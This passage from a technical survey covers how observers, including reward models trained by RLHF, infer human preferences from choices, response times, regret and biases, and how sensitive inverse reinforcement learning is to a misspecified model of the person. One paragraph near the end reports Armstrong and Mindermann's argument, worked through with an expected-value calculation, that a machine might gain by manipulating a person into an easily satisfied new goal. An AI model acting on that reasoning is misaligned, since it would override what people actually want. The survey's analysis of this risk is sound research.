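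They prove that data from standard diffusion models and from standard economic models of noisy choice always satisfy the condition. If the noise is also symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared directly. Under the stronger assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, the observer can predict how often the person would choose each option in a new pair.

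Here "preference" means the average of the person's momentary valuations. A bias that makes the person value tea more every morning would be part of that average, so the method avoids an assumption about random noise but still needs one about systematic error.

### Response times in machine learning

Several research groups have used response times to learn rewards from fewer choices. This should help most when people nearly always choose the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends. The choices barely distinguish the products a customer mildly dislikes from those they detest, but customers skip the detested ones faster.

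Their method scores each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average score by the average decision time. For the tea drinker this is 0.462/1.85 = 0.25, which equals μ/a. As long as caution is the same for every pair, dividing by a doesn't change the order of the preferences. Li and colleagues fitted diffusion models to the participants in three datasets of human choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate new answers. A system with a fixed amount of time to ask questions found the best option more reliably if it used response times as well as choices. It did almost as well when the share of each response time spent reading the question, rather than deciding, was unknown.

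Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural networks and to data in which the observer doesn't select the questions. With their method, small errors in estimating the average response time have almost no effect on the inferred reward. They prove that the variance of the inferred reward grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but only linearly when response times are used as well. Applying their formulas to a single pair of options, with a = 1, shows how large the difference can be.

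| Difference in reward | Share choosing the better option | Comparisons needed without times, relative to with times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.8 times as many |
| 3 | 99.8% | 34 times as many |
| 5 | 99.995% | 1,100 times as many |

In one of their experiments, the average squared error of the inferred rewards fell from 13.1 to 9.3 for the least cautious simulated people and from 20.2 to 10.1 for the most cautious. The loss from acting on those rewards fell less, by 15% and 18% respectively, which is unsurprising because a better estimate of how strongly someone prefers an option rarely changes which option is best. When caution is unknown, the method estimates the reward divided by a, as Li and colleagues do.

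Sawarni and colleagues generated all their response times from the same diffusion model that the method assumes. Even in a test with real images, the preferences came from a computer program and the times from the diffusion model. These results therefore show how much response times could add if people behaved like the model.

Real response times have been less useful so far. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the times, and compares them only within groups, such as one person's answers. If someone picks tea over coffee in one second and cake over fruit in three, the method treats the preference for tea as the stronger one. In simulations where people differed in speed, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a method based on choices alone.

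Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared texts written by language models. The real response times did not help. They suggest that this may be because the recorded times included the time workers spent rating the texts on several criteria and justifying their answers.

The same data contained two other signals of how strong a preference was. Using the agreement among the four judgements of each pair raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement is a reasonable sign of strength only if people make errors independently, because a shared bias also makes them agree.

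### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, uses comparisons like those in MultiPref. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually uses the Boltzmann formula with the same β for every comparison. Earlier work by Ghosal and colleagues let β differ between kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own β.

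They use a language model as a judge to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ is the level of suspicion at which β is one half, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. The probability D applies to the answer the person chose, not to the question, so a person who gives the unbiased answer to a tricky question keeps a high β.

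A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three out of four people choose a biased answer over an unbiased one. If everyone has the same β, the biased answer gets the higher reward, whatever that β is. With separate values, the unbiased answer gets the higher reward if the β of the person who chose it is more than three times the β of each of the others. For example, let θ be 0.5 and k be 10. If the judge assigns a D of 0.8 to the biased choices and 0.2 to the unbiased one, β is 0.05 for the biased choices and 0.95 for the unbiased one. The ratio is far above three, so the unbiased answer gets the higher reward. If the judge is less certain and assigns 0.55 and 0.45, the values of β are 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio is then less than two, and the biased answer still gets the higher reward.

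Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, the larger with about 29,000 items. They paired an unbiased answer with a biased one for each question and simulated the human labels, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger set, the language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training, 67.6% after training with variable β, and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. The fixed values, from 0.1 to 1.0, all did about equally badly, as the simple case predicts. With variable β, the model still chose the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time when five labels out of six favoured the biased one.

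The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On each of the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method gained more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. On the four biases where the judge was less than 55% accurate, little better than guessing, the method gained at most 1 point.

The judge was a general-purpose language model, so its judgments about bias draw largely on what people have written about biases. For some kinds of bias in the larger set, however, it systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judge's verdicts, which rules out a kind of sign flip. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated right answers from biased ones on questions where they knew both. The method thus combines a prior about human error with calibration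 on tasks that have known answers.

Logic or probability theory gives the right answer to many of these questions. In a well-known example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. There is no comparable right answer when people choose between drinks or between two polite replies.

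Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people explicitly said. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. That reply is convincing for Linda, but less so for the person who keeps the default tea. A judge that classified keeping the default as a bias would assign a low β to that choice every morning, even if the person kept it because they didn't want to press a button.

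## What makes a pattern of behaviour a bias rather than a preference?

Suppose we switch the default on a drinks machine and find that, at β = 1, a person's liking for tea contributes 0.2 to the log-odds of their choice and the default contributes 0.4. We still wouldn't know whether the 0.4 is an error. If it is, they would gain 0.2 by pressing the button for tea when coffee is the default. But the 0.4 might instead reflect how much they dislike pressing the button, in which case they would lose 0.2. An assistant that can only give advice needs to know which is true to decide whether to recommend pressing it.

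Only a normative assumption can settle whether a pattern of behaviour is a bias or a preference. Armstrong defines this as an assumption that favours one of two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy, so it works like a change to their prior odds. Since no observation can support the assumption, he regards it as part of the definition of the person's reward, not as a means of discovering that reward. Someone who believes there is an independent fact about what people want could accept the same mathematics but hold that the assumption is true or false, even though behaviour cannot show which.

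### What people agree on

Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, and hardly anyone would say they like paying more for chocolate when their social security number ends in high digits. The forum post *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes extracting the assumptions that people already use to interpret one another. An observer who had these assumptions could infer anyone's reward, whereas directly learning one person's reward would reveal nothing about anyone else's. A commenter objected that the assumptions are as hard to identify as preferences, since both are in people's heads. The author agreed that extracting them is no easier, but did not think it impossible.

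An observer would also have to choose whose judgement to use. Judgements differ between cultures and people, and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that any division of behaviour into wants and errors contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and how they were asked. They add that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that untrained judgement is not good at finding them. Even with anchoring, nobody can tell by intuition how much of a £6 bid for chocolate is due to the anchor.

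Another option is to let people judge their own choices. In *When Choices are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) gave laboratory participants an incentive to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider when their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed. A majority wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to do so, so Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret most violations in their sample as mistakes. In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez let people reconsider their decisions in economic games, and concluded that most departures from the theory were preferences. Both results may be right, since a player who gives money away may simply want to be generous. But both interpretations depend on the assumption that a revised choice is better evidence of what someone wants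 than the original choice, so a participant who revised a choice only to look consistent would count as having corrected a mistake.

### Regret as evidence

Armstrong has proposed using regret, in the everyday sense of wishing things had gone differently, as evidence about the reward. In his example, someone receives either a sword or a phone at random. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. If we treat these statements only as actions, we can't tell from them which gift the person values more, because the person may just enjoy making them. If we assume that expressed regret reflects the reward, we can infer that the person values the sword more.

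This does not yet show that the person is rational. They might want to hide their liking for the sword and fail every time by saying the opposite of what they intend. But suppose they can also influence which gift arrives and repeatedly try to get the sword. Given the assumption about regret, someone who always acted against their own wishes would have avoided the sword. The remaining rival explanation needs a planner that is sensible about getting gifts but perverse about discussing them. A planner that is sensible about both is simpler, so a preference for simplicity now gives some reason to think the person is rational.

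Armstrong thinks the main weakness is that the meaning of expressed regret depends on context. Someone who gets the phone from a beloved but formal relative will probably say they are delighted, whatever they feel. If regret is genuine only in certain situations, the observer needs a long description of those situations, and the sensible explanation is no longer clearly simpler. Some people regret every choice they make. People also regret bad luck, as when someone sensibly declines travel insurance and then loses a suitcase. A machine that treated regret as the whole of the reward could do well by keeping people from finding out what they had missed.

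An observer can ask people which of their actions they genuinely regret, but must then assume that the answers are correct. For example, a person who never takes their evening pill may say each morning that they wish they had. This is evidence that they forget the pill, rather than not caring about it, only if the observer gives more weight to what they say in the morning than to what they do at night.

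### Alice calls

So far the observer has relied on what people do and say. Looking inside the decision-maker might provide better evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with a hand of poker. Xavier O'Rourke devised the example, which also appears in the forum post *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*.

Alice and Bob are playing Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are 7♥, 10♣, 10♠, Q♣ and K♦. Alice holds K♣ and K♥, which gives her three kings and two tens. Bob wins only if he holds the other two tens, which would give him four of a kind. If his cards are random, the chance of this is 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently.

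Alice can call, in which case she and Bob compare hands, or fold, which gives Bob the money. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win a large sum. These two rewards are exact opposites for this one hand.

| | Alice expects to have the better hand | Alice expects Bob to have the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
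| She wants to lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

When Alice calls, either she wants the money and trusts the odds, or she wants to lose and trusts her reading of Bob. Asking her may not help, because people have strong motives to mislead others about both poker and attraction. Her other behaviour may not help either. If she wants the money, she might still accept a date with Bob as a consolation prize, and if she is attracted to him, she might have played hard all evening so that he would savour his final victory.

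In practice we would expect to learn what she wants eventually, for example by seeing what she does when she glimpses Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that this works only because we already model people in a narrow way. An agent could want Bob and still behave in every situation like a woman who wanted money, but we would not consider that agent human.

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that we can read Alice's algorithm. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The estimate is 0.999, so she calls. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. If his confidence lowers the estimate to 0.2, she also calls. Both algorithms make her call, but the first seems to be for winning money and the second for losing it.

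### What the variables mean

This reading assumes that the variable called "chance of winning" is what its name suggests. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* examines an algorithm that combines two numbers, one computed from the cards and one from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the result is high enough. The card number is fairly easy to interpret, because it rises as Alice's hand improves relative to a random one. The number for Bob's behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose it falls when he looks confident, and Alice relies on it alone and folds. If she takes confidence as a sign of good cards, she is folding to avoid a loss. If she thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer, the low number means that his cards are poor, and she is folding in order to lose.

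The post suggests looking at how the number changes. If it moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is probably an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. But people can also learn badly. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" for "dolphin", and Alice chooses "New York", which is on the coast. Suppose her model of Bob's associations gets worse with every round. We could say either that she is trying to win but misunderstands him, or that she is trying to lose and is using a deliberately reversed model of him. The first description is more convincing if the faulty part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him.

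Armstrong separates these problems by the observer's access to the agent. With black-box access, the observer can find out what the agent does in every situation. White-box access also reveals the algorithm. Structured white-box access adds labels for the parts that serve as beliefs, preferences and the action selector. Simplicity is a reasonable guide to choosing among the many algorithms that produce the same behaviour, but a poor guide to choosing the labels. The simplest labelling treats nearly the whole algorithm as the action selector and reduces beliefs and preferences to channels that pass information along, which is the indifferent planner again.

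To rule this out, the observer needs a fuller account of what a preference is. Armstrong suggests, for instance, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and that sudden changes in them accompany personal crises. A critic replied that the concept of a preference already makes behaviour easier to describe. For example, an observer who knows that each hockey team wants to score in the other's goal can predict how every player's movements will change when the teams switch ends. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description isn't necessarily the best one for finding preferences, but agreed that the question deserved empirical study.

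For human brains, *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes starting from the models people form of a situation and the labels "better" and "worse" that they attach within those models. A commenter pointed out that someone thinking about a friend also models the friend's labels, and that the proposal doesn't yet show how to tell the friend's labels from the person's own. The commenter also expected neuroscientists to say that their data and models are not good enough, and the author accepted that this use of neuroscience is mostly science fiction for now.

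### Choices that hold in every frame

Economists who advise on policy face the same question when people choose inconsistently. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) tries to answer it without inferring any hidden reward. It describes a choice by the available options and a frame, or "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but should not affect how the options are evaluated. Typical frames are defaults, the order of a list and irrelevant numbers. Option A is unambiguously better than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available, whatever the frame.

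Suppose someone will pay at most £3 for a box of chocolates after hearing a low number and at most £6 after hearing a high one. They always buy at £2 and never buy at £7, so the criterion can rank buying against not buying at those prices. It can't at £5, because they buy only after hearing the high number. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion never produces a cycle in which A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A. They also prove that any criterion that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice. As frames affect choices less, the criterion's rankings approach those of standard economics.

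The method is of little use when behaviour is noisy. Someone who drinks tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on the rest sometimes chooses each when the other is available, so neither counts as unambiguously better. The method also assumes that choices deserve respect because they are choices, so by its standard a person who reliably chose what they disliked would be doing well.

The observer must still decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature of the situation would change if someone else made the decision. A car's colour stays the same when a planner picks the car, so it belongs to the option, while the moment at which the person decides does not carry over, so it belongs to the frame. Suppose someone chooses exercise a day ahead and television when the time comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because the person made it before the temptation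 arose, and others would trust the later one because the person could then feel what was at stake. Bernheim and Rangel note that choices cannot settle this dispute, and they keep both choices. Asking the person which choice to honour does not help either, because the answer is another choice made at a particular moment.

They do allow an observer to discard a choice if the person misperceived the options, through inattention, faulty memory or a wrong forecast, but they want evidence of this beyond the choice. American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This isn't evidence that they want to be run over. Similarly, evidence that a person's memory fails late in the evening would justify ignoring the skipped pill. The normative assumption is that a choice counts only if the person understands the options.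 That is hard to reject, but it doesn't cover someone who understands the drinks machine and still doesn't press the button.

### Mistakes that show up in bets

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, try to recover what a person wants by first measuring their false beliefs. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times, and a person can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45. The person bets on tails. This maximises their perceived chance of winning only if they think the probability of tails is at least 0.55. The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is now due.

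The observer can then use the mistake to find a preference. After six heads, the same person asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails they ask for the reverse, and with no previous tosses they don't mind which berry goes with which side. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy would choose this way if they liked blueberries more. Without a theory of the mistake, the observer couldn't tell from these choices which berry the person prefers.

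To call the bet a mistake, Köszegi and Rabin must assume that a dollar is worth the same to the person whichever way the coin lands. They consider this "painfully reasonable", and it is hard to disagree, but behaviour cannot test it, since the person might enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) they argue that a fully rational model can always match the behaviour predicted by a theory of mistakes, and can either match or reverse the theory's conclusions about well-being. Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if someone imposed the death without offering a choice. Only assumptions from outside the data can rule out such a person, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

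Sometimes a bet shows that a person has made a mistake, but not which mistake. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose to do so now. During labour, she asks for the anaesthetic. Two explanations are plausible. She may have been unable to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what she wants. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out what she really wanted, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Köszegi and Rabin recommend looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the case would remain undecided unless there was evidence that she had misjudged the pain.

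*A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) offers a different rule, under which people stop making mistakes once they have experienced the options. On this rule, the choice of a woman who has given birth both ways would reflect her preference rather than a mistake. But experience may not be enough. Köszegi and Rabin cite a study by Giordano and colleagues in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who were not craving at the time offered significantly less than those who were, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation and knew it well.

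### Good use of a limited mind

The assumptions so far separate errors from wants, but under resource rationality some of those errors may not be errors. On this view, people have limited time and computing power, and they do well if they choose the best way of deciding, given the time and effort it takes. Suppose comparing electricity tariffs would take an evening that a person values at £40, and would save them £30 on average. Staying with their current supplier is then their best choice, even though it looks like a bias towards the default.

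This does not mean that the person wants the default tariff. An assistant that could compare the tariffs without any effort from them should still do so and switch supplier. The effort of comparing explains why they kept the default, so their behaviour is weak evidence of which tariff is better.

The observer usually doesn't know the cost of comparing. If the person could have saved £100 and still didn't compare, they might value the evening at more than £100, or they might be making a mistake. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) developed a test of whether a pattern of apparent mistakes is consistent with people gathering information optimally at some cost, and showed how much choices can reveal about that cost. The test can rule out this explanation but can't confirm it, because a pattern that passes may have other explanations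 too.

Whether a rule of thumb counts as a bias also depends on the situations in which it is judged. In a shop, a high price often indicates that a product is valuable, so it is sensible to let the price affect an estimate of the product's value. The same habit is an error when the number comes from a social security card. If the relevant situations are those our ancestors faced, the approach is open to Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that evolution's goals are not ours.

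### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of these methods assume that the person has a preference to infer, but anchoring suggests that they may not. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that anchored valuations were otherwise orderly, a pattern known as coherent arbitrariness, and took this as evidence against inferring preferences from choices. If one number leads a person to value the chocolates at £3 and another at £6, perhaps they had no value in mind before someone asked. Alice may also have had no settled preference. A commenter on the poker example suggested that people with two nearly equal desires often decide afterwards what they wanted, so if she ends up with Bob, she will conclude that she wanted him.

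An observer who asks people what they prefer could then be creating their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether researchers can influence people to express preferences that better fit the model an algorithm assumes. Such influence could make the inference more accurate if a stable reward lies behind the answers, but it could change what the researchers are trying to measure if people form the preference while answering.

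Armstrong and Mindermann show why a machine might exploit the uncertainty. Suppose it can either leave a person alone, which is worth 10 under their present reward, or manipulate them into pursuing a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. Manipulation is worth 9 under the present reward and 50 if the new goal counts as what they really want. If the machine gives that possibility a probability of only 5%, the expected value of manipulation is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 9, or about 11.

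One reply is that preferences are only partly arbitrary. The anchor moved the highest price the person would pay for the chocolates between £3 and £6, but they would buy at £2 in either case, which is enough to meet Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. Other wants, such as not being run over, hardly depend on the question asked. Another reply, which the commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* gave as a rough definition, is that a person's values are what one would conclude they are after a great deal of time, information and reflection. Under this definition, today's answers can be wrong. But nobody can know the result in advance, and two people who start from the same confusion might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they met first.

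Armstrong accepts that values do not exist ready-made in the world, and proposes to build them from people's many partial judgements, giving more weight to clear cases and to people's views about their own preferences. An assistant using this method could buy the chocolates at £2 and decline them at £7. At £5 it would have to ask the person, and mentioning the price might anchor their answer.

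## What happens when an added assumption is wrong?

Suppose a person prefers coffee to tea by 0.2 units, with β = 1, but the drinks machine makes tea by default, which adds 0.4 to the log-odds of tea. The log-odds of tea are then −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the person drinks tea on 55% of mornings. An observer who doesn't know about the default infers that the person prefers tea by 0.2 units, when they prefer coffee by that amount.

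After 100 mornings, the observer's 95% confidence interval for the preference runs from −0.19 to 0.59, so a liking for coffee is still possible. After 10,000 mornings, it runs from 0.16 to 0.24, and the observer is confident in a false conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warned that more data may not help when the model is wrong. As the data grow, the estimate settles on the reward that makes the assumed planner's predictions best match the actual behaviour, and this may not be the true reward.

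Wrong assumptions about rare choices mostly distort the estimated size of a preference. Someone who takes coffee on one morning in 10,000 and tea on the rest has log-odds of 9.2 in favour of tea. If accidental slips raise that to one morning in 1,000, the log-odds fall to 6.9. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in behaviour, but an observer who overlooks the slips will underestimate the preference by 2.3. If the person chose tea and coffee about equally often, the same change of 0.09 percentage points would shift the estimate by only 0.004.

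### How accurate must the model be?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model of the person guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the person's actual choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted probability. In the default example, a model that has the true reward but ignores the default predicts that the person chooses tea 45% of the time, when the actual rate is 55%. This gives a KL divergence of 0.02.

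Their first result shows that a small error in the model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any finite set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers bring more reward. The observer sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person's odds of choosing a number in a tiny region around 1 are a billion times higher than the model predicts. If this region covers a trillionth of the scale, the person still chooses from it less than once in 1,000 choices, so their behaviour diverges only slightly from the model.

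The construction places the bias exactly where the recorded data happen to lie. An observer who watched this person 1,000 times would expect nearly all the choices to fall outside that region, where the assumed model is right. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial and unlikely in practice.

Their second result gives conditions that exclude such cases. The main one is strong log-concavity, which means that as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c, a positive number. They also assume that a single set of parameters fits the data best. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2D/c, where D is the KL divergence under the true reward.

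With unlimited data, the observer chooses the parameters that give the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. If the true parameters are at a distance d from the chosen ones, the curvature means that their average log-probability is at least cd²/2 below the maximum. It is also at most D below the maximum, since no model can predict the actions better than the person's own policy does. So cd²/2 is at most D, and d² is at most 2D/c.

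For the tea drinker, if preferences can only lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.197. With D = 0.02, the error in the preference is at most 0.45. The actual error was 0.4, so the bound is fairly tight, but it doesn't guarantee the correct sign for a preference as weak as 0.2. If preferences can be as strong as 10, c falls to 0.000045 and the bound rises to about 30, which is more than the whole range of possible preferences. When someone already takes tea nearly every morning, a stronger preference hardly changes their choices, so a small error about those choices corresponds to a large error in the reward.

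Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence D for particular biases. When the assumed discount factor γ is wrong, the bound is proportional to the error in γ, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, an assumed γ of 0.98 and an actual γ of 0.97, the bound is 667.

Log-concavity can fail in simple problems. It roughly requires that an action that has become less attractive as a reward θ grows cannot become more attractive again. In one grid of nine cells, a walker does best by going up when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who sees the walker go up therefore has evidence for both a low θ and a high one.

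### Experiments with landers

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on three small grids, where a simulated walker could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3. The observer had to infer the goal's value, and assumed that the walker was noisily optimal. In fact, the walkers either underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction or discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence between the observer's model and the walker, but less than proportionally. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There the observer had to infer the pad's location, and the simulated players either had false beliefs about the engines or were still learning.

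They then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy increased, the inferred position became more accurate, and small errors in the model never produced a very inaccurate estimate.

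This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the models were improved by mixing in more of the human policy, which moves them straight towards the truth. A researcher usually corrects one bias at a time, which can increase the error. Suppose the tea default adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing tea and an awkwardly placed tea button subtracts 0.4. An observer who ignores both infers the right preference, while one who corrects only for the default is wrong by 0.4. The bound still holds, because the correction makes the model's predictions under the true reward worse. But nobody can measure how far those predictions diverge from the person's behaviour without already knowing the true reward.

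### Which errors does a planner tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors are harmless regardless of their size. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the person's actual planner. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and, with unlimited data, infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed planner is robust to this misspecification if R′ is always equivalent to R.

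The definition also requires that the planners f and g differ, that f lead to an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can. The last condition means that the person never does anything the observer's model rules out, so the observed policy alone could never reveal the mistake.

Skalse and Abate count two rewards as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that, under either standard, a planner that meets the condition on correct use is robust exactly when the real person acts as the planner would under some equivalent reward. The table shows what this implies for the usual planners.

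| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | An exact condition with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

A choice among three drinks illustrates the Boltzmann row. Tea is worth 2, coffee 1 and water 0. The observer assumes β = 1, but the person takes tea 60% of the time, water 30% and coffee 10%. The observer infers that tea is better than water by log(60/30), or 0.69, and better than coffee by log(60/10), or 1.79. The observer still ranks tea first, so an assistant that can always serve tea will do so. But if the tea runs out, it will serve water, which is worth 1 less than coffee. If the person were instead Boltzmann-rational with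 β = 2, the observer would infer that tea is better than water by 4 instead of 2, and better than coffee by 2 instead of 1, but would still rank all three drinks correctly.

The β in the table may be wrong by any factor, as long as the factor is the same in every state. The earlier case of tea in the morning and cake in the afternoon doesn't meet this condition. The case of the ignored default violates even the weaker condition, because the person took the worse drink most often. A person who forgets the evening pill on most evenings violates it too.

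Assuming that the person plans optimally leaves no room for mistakes, so a single slip forces the observer to conclude that the drinks are equally good. The same happens if the observer assumes a limit of zero on the person's losses.

Even the two standard models of noise can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose going left brings a reward of 1, and going right leads to a choice among four options worth 0.5 each. Ignoring discounting, a person who gets a bonus of weight 1 for unpredictable choices values going right at 0.5 + log 4, or 1.89, and goes right 71% of the time. An observer who assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational about the best continuation infers that right is better by 0.89, when left actually brings 0.5 more reward.

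### Rewards that are close but opposite

A yes-or-no standard cannot distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between rewards. They object to the ordinary distance between parameters that Hong and colleagues used, because doubling a reward moves it far from the original without changing any decision. A reward that favours tea by 0.01 is also very close to one that favours coffee by 0.01, even though the two lead to opposite choices.

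Their alternative, called a STARC metric, compares two rewards by first removing every part of each that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. It then scales what is left of each reward to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The metric runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards.

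Skalse and Abate use this metric to prove that no planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward can guarantee accurate inference when the observed policy is slightly off. For example, the two tiny preferences produce tea on 50.25% and 49.75% of mornings, so a small error in modelling or sampling is enough to mistake one for the other, even though the distance between them is 1.

Skalse adds that the proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size would exclude them. A mistake about a preference of 0.01 also reduces reward by only 0.01 per morning. But if β is unknown, small log-odds can reflect a large preference. Someone who hardly pays attention may have a β of 0.001, and log-odds of 0.01 would then mean a preference of 10 units.

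Statisticians have found the same dependence on how distance is measured. Hong and colleagues cite Owhadi and colleagues, who found that two similar models can lead to opposite Bayesian conclusions, and Sprungk, who found that inference is stable when similarity is measured differently.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in γ or in the transition probabilities can lead to a STARC distance of at least 0.5. The result for γ holds for every planner whose policy doesn't change under potential shaping, including all three in the table, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

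Suppose someone decides each day whether to exercise. Exercising has a reward of a today and b tomorrow, the person's discount factor γ is 0.95, and they exercise on 73% of days. With β = 1, this means that a + 0.95b = 1. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.94 will look for values that satisfy a + 0.94b = 1. The table shows three inferred rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly, and what exercise is worth under each with the person's real γ.

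| Inferred a | Inferred b | Value of exercising at γ = 0.94 | Value of exercising at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.4 | −10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 189 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, exercise is very pleasant at first but has very bad aftereffects, and an assistant that used the correct discount factor would advise against it. The error of 0.01 in γ has a large effect only because b is so large. If the observer knows that b lies between −10 and 10, the value of exercising is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the advice is right.

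This largely reconciles the pessimistic theorems with the results of Hong and colleagues, who assume bounded rewards and a unique best fit. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their conclusion, if the restricted set still contains the true reward. Their earlier paper gives an extreme case in which only one transition carries any reward, so the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. If the true reward has a 95% probability of being in the restricted set, and the observer always selects a reward from that set, any guarantee that holds within the set holds with a probability of at least 95%.

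The third column of the table suggests another way to avoid the problem. An assistant that keeps using 0.94 when it plans will still recommend exercise in every row. More generally, a Boltzmann observer that uses the same wrong γ for inference and planning recommends the action the person takes most often. Problems arise when someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount factor or in a different environment.

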